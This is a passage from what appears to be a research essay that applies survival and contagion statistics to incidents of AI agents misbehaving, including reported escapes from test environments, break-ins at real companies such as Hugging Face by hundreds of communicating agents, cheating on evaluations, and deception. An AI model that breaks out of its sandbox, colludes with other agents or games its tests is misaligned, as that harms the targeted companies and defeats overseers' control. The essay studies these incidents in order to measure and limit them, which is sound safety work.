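If the runs are independent, the number of affected runs follows a Poisson distribution. Observing six affected runs gives a 95% interval of 2.2 to 13.1 for the expected number. Dividing by the number of runs gives a rate between 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 10,800.

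Four of the six runs used the same release on the same test and attacked the same company, so independence is doubtful. If the runs were instead divided equally among four groups, each with its own gamma frailty, the total would follow the negative binomial distribution with θ/4 in place of θ, as it does for a fleet split among several releases.

| Assumption | 95% interval for the rate per run |
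|---|---|
| Independent runs | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| Four groups, θ = 0.5 | 1 in 74,000 to 1 in 7,200 |
| Four groups, θ = 2 | 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 2,300 |

With θ = 2, the highest plausible rate is almost five times as high as under independence, because all four groups could by luck have been less frail than average. Six affected runs would then understate the risk in a typical group.

The wider intervals are for the average rate across all groups of this kind, including future releases and tests. If Anthropic only wanted the average rate for the same four groups in the same proportions, the first interval would still be correct. Someone using the review to predict how the next release will behave should use one of the wider intervals.

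The number of groups and the value of θ in this example are guesses. Estimating them would require the number of runs for each release and each test. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

The count was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic explained that its first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January 2026. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, which is another reason to suspect that environment is an important grouping. If one misconfiguration affected only some of the partner's tests, most of the 141,006 runs may have had little opportunity to cause an incident.

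The seven affected runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. These figures are the lengths of the runs, not the times of the first unauthorized actions. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which researchers could use to date the first event in that run under whatever definition they prefer, but one event time is not enough to estimate a baseline hazard.

### Catalogues without a denominator

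METR's catalogue of 44 incidents clearly defines the event but has no data on exposure. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own capability evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents and two anonymously from companies.

Comparing releases by their number of incidents would be misleading. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, supplied 21 of the 44 incidents. Of these, 13 involved Claude Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may well have been more prone to misbehave, but heavier use, closer monitoring or more detailed reporting could produce the same counts. A company that published nothing would seem to have no incidents. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

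The catalogue is more useful for deciding what to count as misbehavior. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. An analyst could use the catalogue's cases to test whether a proposed definition is too broad or too narrow before applying it to data with a denominator.

A larger collection depends on users to notice and report misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports from public posts, including GitHub issues and discussions on Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and the published set includes only those it classified with at least 90% confidence. The project describes them as "Reports, not verified events."

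Overeagerness is the largest specific category, with 43% of reports, followed by destructive actions with 17%. Unauthorized access makes up 7%. The classifier rated 41% of the reports as involving no real damage and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

These proportions probably reflect what people post more than what agents do. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of their 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%. The share in the public posts is about 50 times as high, though the two projects define severity differently. The difference would make sense if people are far more likely to write about a deleted database than about an agent that ignored an instruction.

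The 3,607 reports cannot provide a rate of misbehavior, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions the posters had or how many other users had trouble and did not report it. Post dates are also a poor substitute for event times, because the hazard depends on how long the instance had been running before it misbehaved.

### How reporting waves imitate clustering

One incident can lead people to look for others. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started its own review in response two days later and announced three incidents on July 30, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January.

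These incidents happened over a period of months, but the public heard about most of them in the summer of 2026. An analyst who used the disclosure dates might see evidence of contagion between agents, when the reports were clustered only because the decision to search for incidents had spread.

Without that search, the incidents might never have been recorded. Anthropic reached two of the three companies affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

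Uneven searching, like uneven monitors, can create false differences between releases. Suppose ten releases are equally dangerous, but their developers search the transcripts of two thoroughly and find every incident, while routine monitoring catches only 10% of incidents in the other eight. An analyst who assumed equal detection would estimate a θ of about 1.65, when the true value is zero. That estimate is larger than the rough 1.4 from Gray Swan's cheating rates, where every model faced the same tests.

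Publicity could have a similar effect on user reports. After a news story about one model, its users might post complaints about problems they would otherwise have ignored, and might recognize misbehavior they would otherwise have taken for an ordinary bug. The number of reports about that model would then rise even if its hazard stayed the same.

Records of misbehavior should include how people searched for it as well as what they found. If a developer reviews every transcript from one release and a tenth of those from another, the exposure for each release should include only the transcripts reviewed.

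### What incident reports would have to add

Most proposals for better incident reports aim to explain individual incidents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They point out that existing databases rely mainly on public information, so they leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. They want investigators to have activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools.

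Much of this would also help an analyst decide how to group instances. Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors, such as training data and system prompts, from contextual factors, such as the task and the tools available. Many instances can share a factor of either kind. A flaw from training is a reason to group instances by release, while a badly configured tool is a reason to group them by deployment.

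For a survival analysis, each report would also need several specific fields:

| Field | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Definition of the event, and whether the action succeeded | Combine reports without mixing attempts and effects |
| Hours and steps from the instance's launch to its first event | Estimate how the hazard changes during a run |
| Date of the event, date of discovery and method of discovery | Recognize reporting waves |
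| Exact release and version of the system prompt | Assign the instance to a group |
| Deployment, including permissions, tools and review rules | Separate the effects of the deployment from those of the weights |
| Other instances it communicated with | Look for contagion |
| When and why the run ended | Judge whether censoring is related to risk |

Supplying exposure data as well would require developers to publish how many instances of each release ran in each deployment, how many steps they took and how many of their transcripts someone reviewed.

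Operators could keep detailed records of every incident and of a random 1 in 1,000 of the uneventful instances, instead of keeping or sharing every transcript. Counting each sampled instance 1,000 times would give a good estimate of the total exposure, and the sample would also show which tools, permissions and review rules the uneventful instances had.

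## Telling shared frailty from contagion and common shocks

Even a complete incident record can show that incidents cluster without showing why. The instances may share a flaw, one instance may have led others to misbehave, or an outside event may have affected many of them at once. The remedy depends on the cause, because cutting off communication between instances won't fix a flaw in their weights, and new weights won't help if a server is giving every agent the wrong permissions.

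### A hazard for each cause

Under shared frailty, each instance's hazard is Z h₀(t) exp(βx), where Z is the frailty shared by all instances of a release. Z stays the same for as long as the release runs, so a frail release has more incidents throughout, but they don't bunch together in time. Isolating the instances doesn't lower the hazard, because they all have the same weights. Replacing the weights lowers it if the new release has a lower Z.

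Contagion needs a hazard that depends on what other instances have done. The usual choice is a Hawkes process, which researchers also use for earthquakes and epidemics. Each event raises the hazard of the remaining instances, and the effect then fades. In a fleet of N instances, a simple version is

h(t) = h₀(t) + (n/N) × Σ ω exp(−ω(t − tₖ))

The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tₖ, and ω sets how quickly their influence fades. Each event eventually adds n/N to the cumulative hazard of every other instance, so it directly triggers about n more events across the fleet, and those can trigger others. If n is below 1, each spontaneous event leads to 1/(1 − n) events on average, including itself. If n is above 1, a single event can set off a cascade that ends only when few event-free instances remain.

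Isolation works well against contagion. If each incident triggers an average of 1.2 others, cascades can spread through the whole fleet. Splitting the fleet into two halves that cannot communicate lowers this number, n, to 0.6, which limits the average cluster to 2.5 incidents. Replacing the weights helps only if the new instances are less easily influenced or start fewer cascades.

In the Marshall–Olkin model of common shocks, each instance has its own hazard λ, and shocks that make every instance fail arrive at rate σ, so each instance's total hazard is λ + σ. The chance that a fleet of N instances has no event by time t is exp(−(Nλ + σ)t).

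Nuclear engineers call the share of the hazard that comes from shocks, σ/(λ + σ), the beta factor. They use it for backup equipment that is supposed to fail independently. If each of two pumps fails 1% of the time when needed, the chance that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent. With a beta factor of 10%, the chance is about 0.11%, or 11 times as high. Shared causes contribute 0.1%, and separate ones contribute 0.9% squared, or about 0.01%.

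Giving instances separate services protects them from a shock that would reach them through a shared one, but isolating them from each other doesn't. Replacing the weights helps only if the shock acts through the weights, as a bad update would. Once a shock has passed, the surviving instances are no more dangerous than before, so an operator who has repaired the fault can restart them.

Whether a fault acts as a frailty or a shock depends partly on when it appears. A network connection left open from the start of a test raises the hazard throughout, like a frailty of the environment. If an engineer opened the same connection halfway through, many running instances might misbehave soon afterwards.

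The next table compares three versions of the 1,000-copy fleet. Each averages one incident a month, with a variance of 3. In the third, a shock arrives about once every 200 months and makes each copy misbehave with probability 2%, which gives a beta factor of 10%.

| | Shared frailty, θ = 2 | Contagion, n = 0.42 | Common shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with no incidents | 58% | 56% | 40% |
| Variance of the count over a year | 300 | 36 | 36 |
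| Timing of incidents | Spread over the whole period | Bursts, with one incident after another | Occasionally many at almost the same moment |
| Isolating instances from each other | No help | Helps | No help if they still share the faulty service |
| Replacing the weights | Helps if the new Z is lower | Helps if the new instances are less easily influenced | Helps only if the shock acts through the weights |

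The monthly counts barely distinguish frailty from contagion, but the yearly counts do, because a release's Z stays the same from month to month, while bursts and shocks in different months are unrelated. An operator with only one release can instead compare the variance of its monthly counts with their mean. The two are equal under a fixed frailty and a constant baseline, whatever the release's Z, whereas under contagion or common shocks the variance here is three times the mean.

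### When frailty and contagion produce identical data

That comparison works only if the effects of contagion fade. Under gamma frailty, an observer should expect a hazard of (1 + θd)/(1 + θA) times the baseline after d incidents, where A is the exposure measured in expected incidents. Suppose a second fleet has no frailty, but incidents cause every copy's hazard to follow this same formula. Both fleets would produce any sequence of incident times with the same probability, so an observer could not tell them apart from event times alone, no matter how many releases were recorded.

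An intervention could distinguish contagion from shared frailty. Suppose θ = 2 and a researcher deliberately makes one copy misbehave before any other incident has occurred. The hazard of every other copy triples in the fleet with contagion but stays the same in the fleet with frailty, because an incident that the researcher caused carries no information about Z.

Real contagion probably wouldn't follow this formula, because one incident's influence would have to last indefinitely and weaken only as the fleet gained exposure. Analysts can therefore make progress by assuming a more plausible form of contagion. In 2006, Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef simulated repeated events with differences in frailty between subjects, changes in a subject's risk after each event (called event dependence), or both. Of the regression models they compared, the conditional frailty model performed best across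 these conditions. It combines a frailty term with a separate baseline hazard for the first event, the second event and so on.

For AI, the subject would be a release, and the first misbehavior of each of its instances would be one of its repeated events. If releases differ in frailty, one with a short wait before its first incident will tend to have short waits before later ones too. If the hazard depends only on how many incidents have already happened, the lengths of successive waits are unrelated. An analyst would need several incidents from each of many releases to use this difference.

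### Whether measured factors explain corporate defaults

Economists have tried to separate the same three causes in corporate defaults, for which they have much better data than anyone has on AI misbehavior. Firms may default together because of a recession (a common shock), because one firm's collapse hurts its suppliers (contagion), or because they share a weakness that nobody measured (shared frailty). These studies use the dates of defaults, so they show how well timing can separate the causes.

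In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether defaults are independent once we know each firm's measured risk. Their data covered 2,770 US firms and 495 defaults between January 1979 and October 2004. They estimated each firm's hazard from its debt and volatility, its stock return over the past year, the return on the stock market, and a short-term interest rate.

They then changed the clock. One unit of the new time lasts until the estimated hazards of all surviving firms add up to one expected default, much as A measures a fleet's exposure. If defaults are independent given the hazards, the number in each interval of new time follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The actual variances were higher:

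| Expected defaults per interval | Number of intervals | Mean defaults | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.20 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.25 | 10.37 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.33 | 14.93 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.39 | 20.07 |

Das and colleagues rejected the Poisson distribution for every interval length, with p-values of 0.0008 or less. The excess is fairly small. A hidden factor that multiplied every firm's hazard, with a variance of about 0.1 between intervals, would account for the last four rows. Measured factors explain most of the clustering, since matching the data required an extra correlation of only 1% to 4%. Other researchers had estimated about 14% to 20% without controlling for measured factors.

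The excess also tended to persist from one interval to the next, and intervals with eight expected defaults lasted a little over five months on average. This fits a hidden factor that changes slowly, although contagion with long delays could produce the same pattern.

The extra clustering could also come from a measured factor left out of the model. When Das and colleagues added industrial production growth, which helped predict defaults, the evidence for extra clustering weakened only slightly. One test statistic fell from 3.48 to 3.25 standard deviations above its expected value.

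Other choices made more difference. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, used almost the same default histories, from 1982 to 2006, but a different hazard formula, and the tests no longer rejected independence. Lando and Nielsen concluded that the method mainly tests whether the hazard formula is right. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* reports that most of the rejections also disappear when the hazards come from earlier data and the analysis uses the timing of defaults within each month.

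The same test would be useful for a fleet running one release, since a fixed Z cannot produce extra clustering between intervals. If the counts varied too much, the cause would have to be contagion that fades, a common shock, a frailty that changes over time, or an error in the baseline hazard. Such an error would be hard to rule out, since no formula for an AI agent's hazard is as well tested as those for corporate defaults.

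### Adding an unobserved common factor

*Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) estimated the hidden factor directly from almost the same data, with 2,793 firms and 496 defaults. The model multiplies every firm's hazard by exp(Yₜ), where Yₜ is an unobserved quantity that drifts from month to month and tends to return to zero. The whole economy is one group, so the evidence comes from changes in the shared factor over time, whereas estimating θ for AI releases requires comparing groups.

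The fitted factor moved by about 12.5% a month, and a typical change faded by half in a little over three years. Its effect on default rates was roughly three times as large in 2001 as in 1995. The default data were about 80,000 times as probable under the model fitted with the factor as under the model fitted without it.

Duffie and colleagues used this model to forecast how many of the 1,813 firms active in January 1998 would default over the next five years. They compared three versions of the model, which kept each firm's risk the same across versions but connected the hidden factors differently.

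| Hidden factor | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each firm | 144 | 150 |
| Same uncertain starting level, then separate changes | 180 | 204 |
| Common to all firms throughout | 216 | 265 |

The actual number was 195. Someone who ignored the shared factor would have thought such a bad period almost impossible. In the second row, a release's frailty is uncertain but fixed. The third row adds the risk that the shared factor gets worse for everyone during the forecast period.

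Including the factor did not improve predictions of which firms would default, and it mattered only for the total number of defaults. An operator might likewise find that modeling frailty does not help predict which instance will misbehave next but is essential for estimating the chance of a large cluster.

Duffie and colleagues did not model contagion, but they tried adding the previous year's default rate as a predictor, which could capture some of it. Although this rate was statistically significant, the model without the hidden factor still gave far too little probability to years with unusually few or many defaults.

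### Adding contagion to the common factor

Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, modeled measured factors, a hidden common factor and contagion together. They rejected the hypothesis that the measured and hidden factors alone explained the clustering, and found strong evidence that a default directly harms other firms. No significant clustering remained after they accounted for all three.

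Sipics (2009), in *Financial Mathematics ’08*, reports that earlier work by Azizpour and Giesecke on defaults from 1970 to 2006 found that frailty and contagion contributed about equally to the rise in the expected default rate after a default. The frailty part of that rise comes only from the information the default gives about the unobserved frailty.

In a conference discussion, Schwenkler (2021) compared forecasts from models with and without frailty and contagion, in all four combinations. Models without frailty tended to understate the risk, while models without contagion gave forecasts that were too spread out. This spread may be because a model without contagion can fit a burst of defaults only with a larger change in the hidden factor. The same could happen with AI incidents. In the 1,000-copy example with n = 0.42 and no frailty, an analyst who saw only monthly counts and assumed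 frailty would estimate θ at 2, although the true value is zero.

Less detailed data make the separation harder still. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, used only yearly default totals for firms rated by Moody's between 1920 and 2023. Mori first fitted a model in which a few firms default by themselves and each of those defaults can infect every other firm. The fit implied that 1.8% of firms default each year and 0.11% do so spontaneously, so contagion would account for about 94% of defaults. But a model with no contagion, in which a common factor changes every firm's risk, fitted the same totals better.

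Mori then added contagion to the common-factor model. This substantially improved the fit for all firms together and for firms with low credit ratings, but the evidence was weaker for highly rated firms. A second kind of contagion, which starts after one infectious default and doesn't grow with further ones, explained little that the common factor did not.

These results depend on the assumed shape of the common factor's distribution. If that shape were unrestricted, the common factor could reproduce almost any pattern of clustering in the totals of interchangeable firms without any contagion. Mori reached the same conclusion with two different shapes, which is reassuring, but other shapes could still give a different result.

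Das and colleagues had about 500 dated defaults and detailed records of each firm, yet changing the hazard formula undid their main result. Existing records of AI misbehavior are much too sparse for such an analysis. But AI researchers can run experiments that economists can't, because they can disconnect agents, change their weights and restart them from the same state.

### A model of agent fleets

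*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI agent fleets that includes both shared exposure and contagion. The parameter values are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real deployments as the central open problem. The paper therefore shows what follows from its assumptions but provides no evidence about how often agents misbehave together.

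In their model, agents built on one foundation model share an exposure that adding more agents cannot dilute. Similarly, in the earlier formula for incident counts, adding instances never brings the relative variation below √θ. Contagion depends on which agents rely on each other. Below a certain threshold a failure stays local, and above it the failure can spread through the network. This threshold corresponds to n = 1 in the continuous-time version, which uses a Hawkes process.

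Nagaraj and Lee find that separating agents into segments, and making them different enough that one exploit doesn't work on all of them, can limit contagion. Neither measure removes the common exposure. To remove it, an operator has to prevent the harmful action altogether or stop relying on the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental event, such as a bad update, as a common shock.

Agents can also influence each other by persuasion. When agents defer to their peers, each one's behavior depends on the average behavior of the fleet, which multiplies the original harm. If agents defer more under stress, their failures become correlated even without an outside shock. Persuasion can bypass technical barriers too. Two groups of agents with no access to each other's systems might still read the same messages, so an operator who wants to isolate them has to block both system access and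 shared messages.

The paper's strongest conclusion is that monitoring cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. This depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it doesn't apply where a monitor can hold an action for approval before it takes effect.

### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is the clearest known case of AI agents influencing each other's misbehavior. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, examined it at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the main counts and dates.

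OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, starting on July 7 or 8. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The first message on their main communication channel came on the evening of July 8, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

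Conditional independence clearly failed. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received an assignment that traced back to a single other agent. METR also found that agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. No value of Z would make such agents independent, so it would be wrong to multiply their separate chances of having no event, as the group likelihood does.

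Other causes were present too. Many of the agents ran on the same weights, although OpenAI had launched several different models. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. A badly designed task given to many agents raises their hazards together even if they never communicate.

About 58% of the agents that communicated joined the attack, but this figure cannot measure the effect of communication because METR's analysis includes only agents that used the channel and so has no comparison group. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the channel, and might also have been more likely to misbehave without it. An analyst would need to know how many agents with impossible tasks never found the channel, and what those agents did.

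The definition of misbehavior also matters. If it includes unauthorized communication, about 1,200 agents had a first event, most of them before the attack began. If it includes only the attack, there were about 700 events, and the earlier communication is a possible cause of them. Contagion could be much stronger for the attack than for the communication.

The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, so part of the surge on July 11 may come from having more agents. Many runs then stopped early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. An analysis would need each agent's launch time, the time it first read a message from another agent, and the reason its run ended.

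### Comparisons that would separate the causes

A sandboxed experiment could vary the three conditions that were present together in July:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated and connected runs | Weights and tasks | The effect of communication, including contagion |
| Solvable and impossible tasks | Weights and communication | A source of risk that comes from the task |
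| Different weights | Tasks and communication | Differences between releases |

Researchers would need to test all the combinations, because the effect of one cause may depend on the others. Communication might have little effect when agents can solve their tasks and a large one when they can't. An experiment with only solvable tasks would then make connecting agents look safe. Likewise, seeing mostly patient peers had almost no effect in the marshmallow-style test, but it might have one under other conditions.

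For connected runs, the number of separate fleets matters more than the number of agents. With n = 0.8, the variance of the incident count is about 25 times its mean, so 100 incidents would give about as much information about the average rate as four independent ones. Twenty fleets of 50 agents would be much more useful than one fleet of 1,000. The researchers should also check that the agents meant to be isolated are in fact isolated, since OpenAI's were not.

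Agents that can communicate might misbehave more because they share useful information, so even a clear difference between connected and isolated runs would not show that misbehavior itself is contagious. To test contagion directly, researchers could add a scripted agent to every connected fleet and have it misbehave at a random time in half of them. If the other agents' hazard then rose only in those fleets, the scripted misbehavior would be the cause.

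Fleets that mix two releases would help separate contagion from the effect of shared weights. If an incident in one release were followed by incidents in the other, shared weights could not be the only link between them. OpenAI's records might already allow a rough version of this comparison, since the July agents ran on several models.

A common shock is easier to study, because researchers can choose when it happens. They could introduce the same fault, such as an incorrect permission, into isolated runs at a random time. Because the agents can't communicate, a jump in the hazard of many agents at that moment would measure the effect of the shock without contagion. Repeating the test with several model releases would show whether some respond much more strongly than others. If so, replacing the weights would also reduce the damage from shocks.
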